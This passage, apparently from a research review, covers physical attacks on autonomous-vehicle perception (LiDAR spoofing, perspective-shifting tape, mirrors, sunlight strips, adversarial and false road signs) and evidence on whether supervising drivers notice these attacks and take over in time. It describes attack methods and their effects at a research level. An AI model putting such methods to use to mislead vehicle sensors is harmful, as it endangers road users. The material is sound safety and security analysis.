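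The vehicle also had an older LiDAR, without randomized timing or fingerprinting, and its software found objects by grouping nearby points, a simpler method than a neural network. The claim that a modern automated car would hit someone at 60 kilometers per hour therefore combines results from different sensors, software and speeds. This is plausible because the hiding attack worked at high speed and caused a collision at low speed, but no one has tested the full sequence. Before publishing, Sato and colleagues informed companies that use LiDAR in Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. They acknowledged that services such as Waymo's may have their own defenses.

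Combining LiDAR with cameras is not a complete defense against spoofing, although the cameras might contradict a false LiDAR reading. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that simple LiDAR spoofing failed against the combined sensors but a more careful version succeeded.

### Tape, mirrors and a car that misjudges its position

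The roadside laser has to keep hitting the sensor to work, whereas tape on the sensor's cover moves with the car and needs no aiming or timing. In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented what they call a perspective-shift attack, which uses a specific tape to displace objects in the output of a LiDAR or camera. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, notes that the attacker has to touch the car, but that both sensors are within reach from outside and few owners check them for tape.

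A small error in the apparent angle of incoming light causes a position error that grows with distance. With a two-degree shift, a car 50 meters ahead would appear about 1.7 meters to one side of its true position, roughly half a lane. At 10 meters, the error would be only 35 centimeters. In the LiDAR data, the car would seem to slide sideways as the gap closed, while the driver would see it stay in its lane. Software could also find this error harder to recognize than jamming, because the point cloud would still contain sharp, complete objects, but in the wrong places.

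Objects beside the road can cause LiDAR errors without the attacker using a laser or touching the car. A mirror redirects the LiDAR's pulse, but the LiDAR calculates positions as if the light had traveled in a straight line. If the redirected pulse hits something and returns, the LiDAR places that object behind the mirror. If the pulse never returns, the LiDAR records nothing. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used this effect to hide a traffic cone and to create a false obstacle. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible but Detected*, used materials that LiDAR measures poorly. These leave a gap in the point cloud like the shadow behind a real object, which can cause detection errors.

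Laser attacks can also mislead a car about its own position, which many automated cars estimate by comparing the points around them with a map. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which false points corrupted that estimate even in places with plenty of distinctive features. A car that misjudges its position could drift out of its lane on an empty road. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) uses electromagnetic interference instead of a laser to disturb the circuits inside the sensor.

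### What the driver sees

An infrared laser adds nothing visible to the road, whereas a person might notice something odd about a projected pedestrian or a stickered sign. The equipment is also fairly small. In the 2025 road tests, people who might be exposed to the beam wore protective goggles, because an infrared laser can injure people's eyes even though they can't see it.

During these attacks, the driver can still see a pedestrian the LiDAR misses, or an open road where it detects a false wall. But as with a stickered stop sign, a driver who sees the pedestrian has no reason to suspect that the car has not detected the person, and the first clue may be that the car fails to slow down.

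If the car brakes for a false wall, the driver can check the road at once. There is no brief image they could have missed, as there is with a half-second phantom. They may still hesitate to override the car, in case it has detected something they haven't.

The car's display could reveal a hidden object sooner. In the PIXKIT test, the software showed the word "Follow" when it had detected the mock car and was preparing to stop behind it. Under attack it showed "Forward", and that part of the display gave no other warning. A passenger in a driverless taxi can also see the road, but isn't expected to watch it and has no brake pedal within reach. Remote staff could compare the LiDAR data with the camera images if something prompted them to look.

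## What a supervising driver can notice

A supervising driver has three possible clues that the car has made a perception error. Something outside may look odd, such as stickers on a stop sign. The car's display may not match the road, as when Teslas tested by McAfee showed a limit of 85 mph for a 35 mph sign. The car may also drift, brake for no reason or fail to slow down.

An odd-looking sign may be visible well before the car reaches it, which gives the driver the most time to react. It is also the weakest evidence, because stickers on a sign don't show that the software has misread it. Stickers and graffiti are common, and even patterns computed to hide a sign mostly fail on production cars. The display shows more directly what the software has detected, but the driver has to look at it and compare it with the road. A wrong movement gets the driver's attention without any such checking,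 but only after the error has started to affect the steering or brakes. In simulation, a car on a dirty road patch left its lane in 0.9 seconds on average.

A driver who sees a strangely marked sign has reason to act only if they believe such marks can mislead the car. Much of the research on drivers has measured this belief, not whether people notice anything unusual on the road.

### Whether people expect the car to be fooled

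*Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems* (Garcia, Mishler and colleagues, 2022) reports on an online survey of students at Old Dominion University in Virginia. The researchers recruited 281 people and analyzed the answers of the 205 who passed two attention checks. Each participant saw a clean stop sign and one with a colored pattern made by Eykholt's method. No one told them that the second sign was part of an attack. For each picture, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that it showed a stop sign and that current AI technology would classify it as one.

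| Average rating out of 5 | Clean stop sign | Altered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| "I think this image shows a stop sign" | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| AI will classify it as a stop sign | 4.50 | 4.15 |

The participants correctly expected the pattern to cause more trouble for AI than for themselves, but they still mostly agreed that AI would recognize the altered sign. Garcia and colleagues compared this with an accuracy of zero, taken from Eykholt's work, and concluded that people greatly overestimate AI. Participants who reported a better understanding of AI were not significantly more doubtful that it would recognize the altered sign. Those who trusted AI more in driving gave it higher ratings, though the correlation was weak.

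In *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 11 types of sign, from stop signs to roundabout signs. They recruited 230 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and kept 166 for the analysis, removing those who lacked a driver's license, failed an attention check or apparently used software to fill in the answers. For each of 88 pictures, participants rated their own ability to recognize the sign and AI's ability to do so. A quarter of the pictures were clean, a quarter had visible patterns, a quarter had noise too faint for most people to see, and a quarter had their pixels scrambled so that neither a person nor a computer should recognize the sign.

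This time, the alterations made no difference. Averaged across ratings for people and AI, clean signs scored 6.16 out of 7, signs with faint noise 6.16 and signs with visible patterns 6.15. Scrambled signs scored 2.54, so the participants were not simply agreeing with everything. The researchers had expected people to overrate AI most when the noise was invisible, but people rated it about as highly when they could see the pattern.

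Several things could explain why the students in 2022 lowered their ratings and the later participants did not. The samples and scales differed, and the later survey took an average of 55 minutes of nearly identical questions, which the researchers acknowledge may have tired people. The students also saw only two pictures, of the same sign with and without the pattern, which may have drawn their attention to the difference. A driver sees one sign at a time, with no clean copy beside it, so if the comparison prompted the students' doubts, drivers will have fewer of them.

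The 2025 participants also expected both themselves and AI to recognize a sign more easily if they considered it important for safety. Garcia and colleagues object that the software processes every image the same way, whatever the sign means. Familiarity could also explain the result, since people see stop signs often. Either way, a driver who assumes the car is especially good at recognizing important signs may pay less attention at the signs that are most dangerous to miss.

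"Overestimate" needs qualifying, because the accuracy of zero applies to a network that the attacker has targeted, not to cars in general. Most computed patterns failed to hide a sign from the production cars in Wang's tests, so someone who expects a new car to read an altered stop sign will usually be right. Neither survey specified which AI it meant, and in 2025 the researchers did this deliberately to avoid influencing the answers. The surveys give better evidence for a narrower claim, that many people don't seem to know that a sign they can read easily may be unreadable to some software. These people have no reason to be ready for the rare attack that works.

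The gap appears to be wider for roads than for signs. Zhang and colleagues asked 100 American car owners about clean and altered pictures of a stop sign and of a road with a dirty patch. On average, they leaned toward agreeing that AI would cope with both altered pictures. They were clearly less confident in AI than in themselves with the altered stop sign, but they expected AI to find the lane lines on the dirty road about as well as they could. They also expected it to drive more safely on the dirty road than past the altered sign.

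The researchers suggest that people were drawing on their own experience, since drivers cross wet, stained and repaired roads without losing track of the lane. That experience is a poor guide to how openpilot behaves, because the patch steered it out of its lane in nearly every simulated case. The comparison between the clean and dirty road pictures is imperfect, since they also differed in details such as the size of a truck. Still, if an attack looks like ordinary dirt on the road, a driver has little reason to take over before the car starts to drift.

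### What people made of a failure they watched

Zhang and colleagues then tested the clue that should be hardest to miss, the car's own movement. Each participant watched one of two simulated drives of about 11 seconds. The researchers told participants to imagine being in the car and made clear that they had to supervise it.

In one video, a dirty road patch sent the car into the opposite lane, where it hit a truck. Of the 43 people who watched it, 28 described a malfunction, error or confusion in the AI, and 19 said it had misread the lane lines. But 24 mentioned the condition of the road, and several of them thought the patch was ice or water. One participant suggested that black ice had made the car swerve.

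The other 57 people watched a car fail to recognize an altered stop sign and overshoot it, without a collision. Two researchers sorted the written answers by theme and counted 54 that described the car or the AI as stopping at the sign, and 13 that said the AI had not stopped or that a human had intervened. At least 10 answers must have been counted under both themes, so the figure of 54 is hard to interpret. It is safer to say that 44 of the 57 viewers, or 77 percent, mentioned neither a failure to stop nor a human intervention. Only three explicitly said something was wrong with the sign.

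The next question was what information would help drivers "avoid the STOP sign violation". Although this wording nearly revealed why a driver would need to take over, 25 of the 57 replies suggested that the respondent might not understand the reason.

Zhang and colleagues point out that human drivers often overshoot stop signs too, so the car's behavior may not have looked like a fault. The sign's size and angle in the video may also have hidden the pattern. Unlike a driver, the viewers also couldn't feel whether the car was braking. Someone in a real car who expects it to slow down might notice that it isn't slowing, but the video can't show how soon they would notice.

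Neither group thought that an attack was a likely cause. This may not matter in the moment, since a driver who sees the car leaving its lane should steer back whatever the reason. But afterward, a driver who blames ice has no reason to distrust the lane detection and may switch it on again on the same stretch of road. Failures without consequences may also leave trust intact. After the videos, people who had watched the stop-sign failure trusted AI driving more than those who had watched the crash, and the difference was larger than before the videos.

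### Strips of sunlight that few viewers flagged

In *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection*, Mohajer Ansari, Salarpour and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice an alteration while a car approaches it. The alterations were bright strips of sunlight that openpilot had followed as lane lines. Sixty licensed drivers, nearly nine in ten of them under 28, watched recordings of simulated drives, some with the strips and some without. They were to press the space bar whenever something seemed wrong, and again when it was over.

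The researchers report that viewers missed the strips 80 percent of the time in clear weather and 85 percent of the time on a wet road. On their own, these figures suggest that about one viewer in five noticed an attack on a clear day. But the researchers also give a rate of 86 percent for clear-weather clips with no strips, and their definition of this rate is confusing. It probably means that viewers raised no alarm in 86 percent of those clips. Read literally, it would mean that they raised an alarm in 86 percent, which is hard to believe when they did so in only 20 percent of the clips with an attack.

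On that reading, viewers flagged 20 percent of the clips with strips and 14 percent of those without. Most of the alarms in the attack clips may therefore have had nothing to do with the strips. A standard correction for guessing gives a rough estimate of how many viewers really noticed them:

$$p = \frac{H - F}{1 - F}$$

Here $H$ is the share of attack clips that people flagged, $F$ is the share of normal clips that they flagged, and $p$ is the share of attack clips that they flagged because of the strips. The formula assumes that people who don't notice the strips flag an attack clip as often as they would a normal one. With $H$ at 0.20 and $F$ at 0.14, $p$ is 0.07, so people flagged about 7 percent of attack clips because of the strips.

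Even that 7 percent could be chance. If all 60 people had judged one clip of each kind, about 12 would have raised an alarm with the strips and 8 without. The analysis probably included fewer people, because the researchers excluded anyone who had worked out the purpose of the study. On the wet road, 15 percent of viewers raised an alarm, but there is no comparable rate for normal clips, so we can't tell from that figure whether anyone noticed the strips.

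The paper's headline figure is that 83.6 percent of participants failed to detect the strips, but the two attack conditions, at 80 and 85 percent, average 82.5 percent. Including the 86 percent for normal clips raises the average to 83.67, which becomes 83.6 if truncated instead of rounded. The headline figure may therefore include clips with no attack to miss. This is likely but not certain, because unequal numbers of clips in the two weather conditions could also produce 83.6. In either case, the comparison with normal clips is more informative than the headline figure.

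The result could mean that the strips are so ordinary that people can't tell an attacked road from a normal one, as Mohajer Ansari and colleagues argue, or that the test was poor at measuring what people notice. The researchers had told participants that they were testing weather conditions in a video game, so some viewers may have seen the strips but taken them for part of the weather or the graphics. Excluding people who guessed the purpose would also have removed some of those most likely to have noticed something. A clip with an obvious fault, such as a car crossing the center line, would have helped to separate these explanations by showing how readily viewers pressed the key.

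The clips also tested only the strips' appearance. The simulator's built-in driving system, not openpilot, controlled the car, and the researchers describe no swerve for viewers to react to. In the field test, the Honda steered toward the barriers, which would probably have been much easier to notice than a patch of light.

### Patches and false signs that do look odd

Some alterations are much easier to see. Zhou and colleagues seated 30 people, one at a time, behind the wheel of a parked car with openpilot and showed them recorded drives on its monitor. After each recording, the researchers asked whether the participant had noticed anything abnormal that would make them take control. They also showed a still image of the large patch that an earlier group had designed for the back of a truck, and 24 of the 30 participants said they would take over.

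This is the strongest evidence that an odd appearance alone can prompt a driver to act. But Zhou and colleagues describe no comparison with a truck that had an ordinary advertisement on its back, so it is unclear how many people would have said the same about one. The sunlight study shows that some people raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. The question also suggested that something might be dangerous, and pressing an imaginary brake in a parked car has no consequences.

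The group's own patches were digital changes to the camera image, so a driver could see them on the monitor but not through the windshield. Over 75 percent of participants said they would take over when the patch was random noise. With the two faintest versions of the optimized patch, no one said so while watching the video, but up to a fifth did when the researchers stopped the same videos and zoomed in on one frame. The 80 percent for the truck patch also came from a still image, so it is probably higher than it would have been for a moving scene.

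False signs raise a different problem, because the driver needs to recognize that the car could detect a harmless-looking picture as a sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports a study in which 121 people looked at DiffSign's drawings and at patterns from older methods. They were asked whether each picture contained a real sign and whether it was likely to appear in daily life.

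| Picture | Thought it contained a real sign | Thought it likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | 90% | no figure |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |
| Older image-generator method, without the word "STOP" | 26% | 18% |
| Older image-generator method, with the word "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| Older pixel-based pattern | 21% | 12% |

The researchers call DiffSign stealthy because it looked more natural than the other patterns that people did not mistake for signs. But 59 percent of participants did not think its pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so many drivers might well find one strange. They would then have to guess that their car might read it as a stop sign. The study did not ask whether people could guess this, but the answers suggest it would be difficult, since four out of five people did not see a real sign in the picture.

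In a separate test with 100 people, the researchers removed one feature at a time from the description they gave the image generator. Without the word "STOP", 19 percent of participants recognized the image as a stop sign, compared with 35 percent when the usual shape was missing. A driver who depends on the word can easily overlook what the software reacts to. If the car brakes beside a drawing of a panda, the driver may see the drawing clearly and still not connect it with the braking.

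### What the display adds

The car's display can show a driver that the software has accepted something false. When DiffSign made a car display a false limit of 5 kilometers per hour, that number was a better warning than the odd poster that caused it. But in that test, an observer had the job of watching the display, and a driver has other things to look at.

A hiding attack leaves only a missing symbol, which is harder to notice and interpret. Babić and colleagues found that cars often display nothing for clean signs either, so a blank display is weak evidence of an attack. Some cars also show a speed limit only as they pass the sign, so a driver waiting for the symbol gets no advance warning.

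The display also depends on the software that controls the car's movements. If a dirty road patch makes the detected lane lines bend to the left, a screen that draws those lines will match the steering, and only the view through the windshield will show the error. The driver therefore has to compare the screen with the road, because the screen alone could be falsely reassuring.

Zhou and colleagues report that 99 percent of their participants said they would look at the monitor while driving. That figure is impossible with 30 participants, but it presumably means nearly everyone. A third said they would look at it for most of the drive, and 60 percent wanted a larger or more prominent monitor. The participants were in a parked car, describing what they intended to do. Drivers who watched the monitor for most of a trip would see more display errors but less of the road, which they need to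 watch to recognize those errors.

In the stop-sign study, 20 of the 57 people who watched the car overshoot the sign told Zhang and colleagues that the display should explicitly point out the stop sign. One suggested a short message on the dashboard, "so that humans know that the AI knows there is a stop sign". A driver used to such a message could treat its absence as a reason to brake, but would have to notice the absence early enough to stop.

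### How far the tests resemble driving

None of the participants in these studies was driving. Garcia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no study measuring whether people can detect such alterations in realistic driving. The sunlight clips and the videos in the parked car are closer to a real trip than a questionnaire is, but they still differ from one in ways that affect the results.

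The instructions probably make people seem better at noticing alterations than they would be on the road. Someone told to press a key when anything seems wrong is looking for faults, and someone who has just answered questions about one suspicious video will inspect the next more closely, but a driver on a familiar commute has no such prompt. Asking people what they would do also overstates their performance, because they can say "I would take over" without having to decide quickly or risk braking in front of another car.

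Still images also make visible oddities easier to notice, because people can examine them for as long as they like. But they don't convey the car's movement, so a study that uses them can't measure how many drivers would catch an error by feeling the car drift or accelerate. The figure for the truck patch therefore probably overstates how many drivers would react to the patch's appearance, and it doesn't include those who would miss the patch but react to the car's movement.

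The sunlight clips were also less distracting than most real drives, because they showed no other vehicles or pedestrians. Even so, viewers flagged the attack clips barely more often than the normal ones.

Other features of the tests may make people seem less observant than they are. A small video can hide stickers that would be obvious through a windshield, and a simulated scene can make strange light seem normal. Viewers can't feel the steering wheel turn, and a missed stop sign doesn't put them in danger. Zhang and colleagues recommend driving simulators for this reason. Their result for the stop-sign video probably understates how many people in a moving car would notice that it had not stopped, although some would notice only after it crossed the line.

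## Whether drivers keep watching a system that usually works

A driver whose car has steered itself to work every morning for months has little reason to expect a fault. That driver can catch even an obvious attack only if they are looking at the road when it happens and are ready to believe that the car has made a mistake.

### Why attention declines

Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for something that rarely happens. It declines over long uneventful stretches because the mind wanders, often before the person realizes it. This can happen even on someone's first monotonous drive. Complacency develops only after the driver has seen the system succeed repeatedly. A driver who has watched the car handle a thousand bends checks the next one less carefully.

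The paper *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that people struggle to stay vigilant while monitoring automation, even for short periods. Some turn to their phones, and others lose focus without meaning to. Either way, they lose track of the road and the car's behavior, and need time to catch up.

Both problems get worse as the automation gets better. If a car needs correcting every 10 miles, the driver gets several reminders per trip that supervision matters, along with some practice. If it needs correcting every 10,000 miles, many drivers will get about one reminder a year. Researchers call this an irony of automation, because making failures rarer also makes the driver less likely to catch them.

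Drivers' behavior with older and newer systems fits this pattern. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, cites a comparison of systems from a single carmaker. The later systems could steer for longer without interruption, and people using them spent considerably more time on things other than driving.

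### A month with the same car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how drivers' behavior changes over weeks of using partial automation. In an early trial, volunteers drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the volunteers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with the system as at the start. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

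IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a follow-up with 29 people, which gave a less uniform result. Three groups drove Volvos for four weeks with different versions of the software. All three ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more with Pilot Assist on than off. In two groups, this behavior increased in the second half of the month. The third group, whom the researchers had chosen because they drove a lot on highways, was distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout.

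According to *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a few individuals could account for the different patterns because each group had only nine or ten people. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may turn on Pilot Assist first, in which case the automation did not cause all of the extra distraction. For catching an attack, the cause matters less than the fact that drivers look away more while the car depends on them to supervise it.

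Some owners don't think of themselves as supervisors. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports a survey of about 600 regular users of systems from Cadillac, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla. According to the NTSB, the share who felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent, depending on the make. The more comfortable owners also reported doing more things unrelated to driving while at the wheel.

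### Hazards in plain view

Distraction on a highway usually has no consequences. To find out what happens when the automation fails while a driver is distracted, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes that early reports had linked to Tesla's Autopilot. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact in the 109 frontal crashes that had enough video and data.

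| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

At 70 miles per hour, a car covers more than 150 meters in 5 seconds. Yet in 82 percent of the 135 crashes where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In a fatal 2023 crash in Virginia, a Tesla hit the side of a truck turning across a highway, although an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

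Such crashes resemble a successful hiding attack, since the car fails to respond to a real object and the driver doesn't step in. But the figures don't show how often supervision fails, because crash records leave out drivers who look up in time and brake. The investigators also worked backward from a known collision, which may overstate how long the driver had to react, since a truck visible for ten seconds may look like a hazard for only the last four.

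NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had not done enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen its safeguards, and NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024. It has since investigated Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that still requires an attentive driver. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes two investigations. NHTSA opened one in October 2025, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. In March 2026 it escalated the other, which covers 3.2 million cars and concerns whether the system can fail in poor visibility without warning the driver. Neither appears to have closed.

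The same article reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos suggest that a car's safeguards can fail to keep a driver awake, but they don't show how common this is.

Drivers sometimes blame automation for crashes that don't involve complacency. In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

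### What driver monitoring measures

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. The older method uses a torque sensor, which measures the turning force the driver applies to the steering wheel. If the sensor detects no force for a while, the car shows a reminder, then sounds alarms, and may then slow down and lock the driver out of the system.

A second IIHS study tested how people respond to this. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every 3 miles. For about half of them, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. A Tesla owner interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained that the car asks for hands on the wheel when they are already there.

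The warnings changed drivers' behavior. Between the first week and the fourth, the number of warnings per 1,000 miles that escalated beyond the initial reminder fell by 64 percent, but the number of initial reminders rose by 26 percent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the wheel and how quickly a nudge would stop the warning. They also looked away from the road and did other things more often in the seconds around each reminder than they had at first. The sample was small and drivers varied widely. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 times Autopilot locked a driver out.

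Drivers can fail to respond even with their hands on the wheel. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that in 11 of the crashes NHTSA studied, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel, but the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds before the crash.

A camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes gives more direct evidence of attention. Ford uses one in BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain highways. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise on ran into stationary cars at night at more than 70 miles per hour. Three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, and in both cases the camera system had classified the driver as watching the road.

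In the first crash, in San Antonio, the NTSB recovered a record of where the driver looked during the five seconds before the crash. He spent four of those seconds looking at the central screen, in three stretches of 1.0 to 1.6 seconds, and glanced at the road after each for 0.4 seconds or less. Ford's software gave its first alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each glance at the road restarted the count. Alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash had made him look up, but he still spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

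The second driver, in Philadelphia, appeared to look through the windshield throughout the last five seconds before the crash, but a camera image showed her holding a rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position with a phone, the system classified him as looking at the road while he looked at the phone. Complacency was only part of the cause of this crash, since the driver was also impaired by alcohol and traveling 27 miles per hour over the limit.

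Better software could have caught the pattern in San Antonio. To earn a top rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test program, a car must warn a driver who looks away from the road for more than three seconds at once, or for ten seconds in total within any half minute. Only a two-second look at the road resets that total. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

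The United States has no equivalent standard. In its March 2026 report, the NTSB urged NHTSA to adopt one and Ford to improve its software. NHTSA has been investigating BlueCruise since April 2024. Its *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) lists four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones. The investigation has apparently not yet led to a recall.

### Looking at the road without expecting to act

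Even a perfect gaze camera would measure only where the driver is looking. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars tested whether looking at the road is enough. They had 106 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene.

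Reminders to supervise kept some drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Some drivers were also told explicitly that the system had limits and that they were responsible for watching it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking straight at it. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

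With 76 drivers, the true rate is plausibly between 19 and 39 percent. It might be lower on a real road, because people on a test track may assume the organizers won't let them hit anything dangerous, and some drivers would willingly run over a garbage bag. It might also be higher, since these drivers had used the system for only half an hour, while an owner may have had it for years.

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a driving simulator study, supports the same conclusion. It judged drivers generally unsuitable as monitors if they have to recognize a malfunction by comparing what the car does with what it should do. Drivers would have to make that comparison to catch a hiding attack.

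### A bias or a reasonable bet

Researchers disagree about whether low monitoring reflects a human weakness. The NTSB thinks it does. It cites decades of research in various industries that found people poorly suited to supervising automation, and it lists "overreliance" among the probable causes of both BlueCruise crashes. On this view, drivers trust the system more than they should, and their attention slips even when they intend to watch.

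The opposing view is that drivers are responding sensibly to what they have experienced. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) describes the brain as "a statistical organ" that works by reducing the errors in its own predictions. Applied to supervision, this would mean that drivers stop checking a car that always does what they predict. A driver who misses a failure has not necessarily watched too little, either, because attention is limited and even a driver who divided it in the best possible way would miss some rare events.

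A small calculation shows the logic. Watching closely at a junction is worth the effort if

$$p\,q\,L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the car misses the stop sign, $q$ is the chance that a watching driver prevents the consequences, $L$ is the average loss if no one does, and $c$ is the cost of the effort. Suppose the average loss is \$10,000, since most missed signs end harmlessly, watching prevents half of it, and the driver values the effort at 5 cents. If the car misses one sign in 1,000, watching saves \$5 on average and is clearly worthwhile. If it misses one in a million, watching saves half a cent, and a driver who looks at the scenery instead is behaving reasonably by this measure. The break-even point is one miss in 100,000.

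But the driver can't know from experience whether the car's miss rate is above or below that line. Someone who passes ten stop signs a day sees 3,650 in a year. If the car stops at all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as about one in 1,200, using a 95 percent confidence limit. At that rate, the benefit of watching would be around 80 times the burden. Establishing a rate below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 stops without a miss, or 82 years of driving, and the driver would have to watch every stop to count the misses.

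A driver who looks away may also be risking other people's lives. In the two BlueCruise crashes, both Ford drivers had minor injuries, and all three people who died had been in or beside the cars the Fords hit. Looking away can look reckless once $L$ includes everyone's losses, even if it seems reasonable when $L$ includes only the driver's own.

The drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track were looking at the object but misjudged what the car would do. The effort of paying attention may often make looking away a reasonable choice, but it doesn't explain these crashes, because the drivers had already made most of that effort and braking would have taken little more.

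The disagreement affects what carmakers should do. If drivers simply forget to watch, reminders should help. If they are responding to experience, a reminder contradicts that experience, and changing it may work better. For example, IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains that Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on while the driver makes small steering corrections, whereas the Tesla and General Motors systems it covers stop centering the car. The NTSB reports that a car holds its lane less precisely when the driver shares the steering, and that drivers stay more engaged partly because they can feel this. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

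### What an attacker changes

The calculation above uses the car's average error rate over all junctions, but an attacker makes the car much more likely to fail at one chosen junction. If an attack there works half the time, close watching by each driver who passes is worth \$2,500 instead of half a cent, yet the driver gets no sign that the risk has risen.

The overall average hardly changes either. If one junction pass in 10 million involves such an attack, the car's average error rate rises from 1 to 1.05 in a million, and looking away is still the driver's best choice under the formula. A carmaker could publish honest accuracy figures and a driver could use them sensibly, and still neither would be prepared for the attack.

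Ordinary failures also tend to come with clues, such as heavy rain, low sun or worn lane lines, that can lead a driver to watch more closely. Attention may therefore rise when the car is most likely to fail. Someone placing a patch can choose a dry day and a quiet road where drivers have learned to relax, so an attack that works can easily come when attention is lowest. The attacker's options are limited, though, because projected images work best at night and most computed patches fail to hide signs from production cars.

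### What experienced drivers learn

Some evidence suggests that drivers also learn where a system fails, so their trust in it does not always grow. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found that Tesla users who had experienced harsh, unexpected braking became more likely to switch the automation off. One described a car that dropped from 80 miles per hour to about 40 on a clear Interstate, and said that "for the next month or so I didn't use it at all". An owner who knows that the car brakes under a certain bridge can hold a foot over the accelerator there, which a new owner would not think to do.

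Drivers can learn this way only if they notice the error. Sudden braking is hard to miss, but a driver who is looking at a phone may never find out that the car failed to detect a sign, especially if no one was coming the other way. Even people who were watching often overlooked such a failure, as Zhang's stop-sign video suggested. Experience therefore probably prepares drivers better for appearing attacks than for hiding attacks. It could also mislead them, since someone used to overriding false braking may override the car when it brakes for a real pedestrian.

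Drivers who know a system's weaknesses may still not be watching when one of them causes a problem. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either BlueCruise crash or in the earlier crashes it investigated involving Level 2 cars. It warns that familiarity can lead drivers to disengage, because they learn which stretches of road the car usually handles without help.

Researchers do not seem to have directly tested how much this knowledge would help against an attack in an unfamiliar place. Drivers who have learned that their car sometimes misses stopped vehicles could apply that anywhere, but what they have learned about a particular bridge or junction would not help elsewhere, and what they have learned about rain or glare would not help on a clear day. Seeing an altered sign may not help either, since many drivers expect the software to read it.

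Drivers have more reason to look at a map on roads they don't know, though they might also watch those roads more closely. The driver in the San Antonio crash lived in Houston, about 200 miles away, and was following directions to a charging station. The NTSB concluded that the navigation display had probably distracted him.

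## Whether there is time to take over

Drivers who are watching the road and realize that something is wrong may still act too late. If the clock starts when the perception error begins, a driver prevents the harm only if

$$t_{\text{clue}} + t_{\text{recognize}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $t_{\text{clue}}$ is the time until there is something to notice, $t_{\text{recognize}}$ is the time the driver then needs to realize the car has made a mistake, and $t_{\text{act}}$ is the time it takes to move a hand or foot and for the car to respond. The collision or other harm would happen at $t_{\text{harm}}$ if nobody intervened.

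Research on takeovers usually measures time from a warning, so it leaves out the time a supervisor needs to notice a failure. When the system fails without a warning, noticing the failure can take up most of the time available.

### A hidden car at 50 miles per hour

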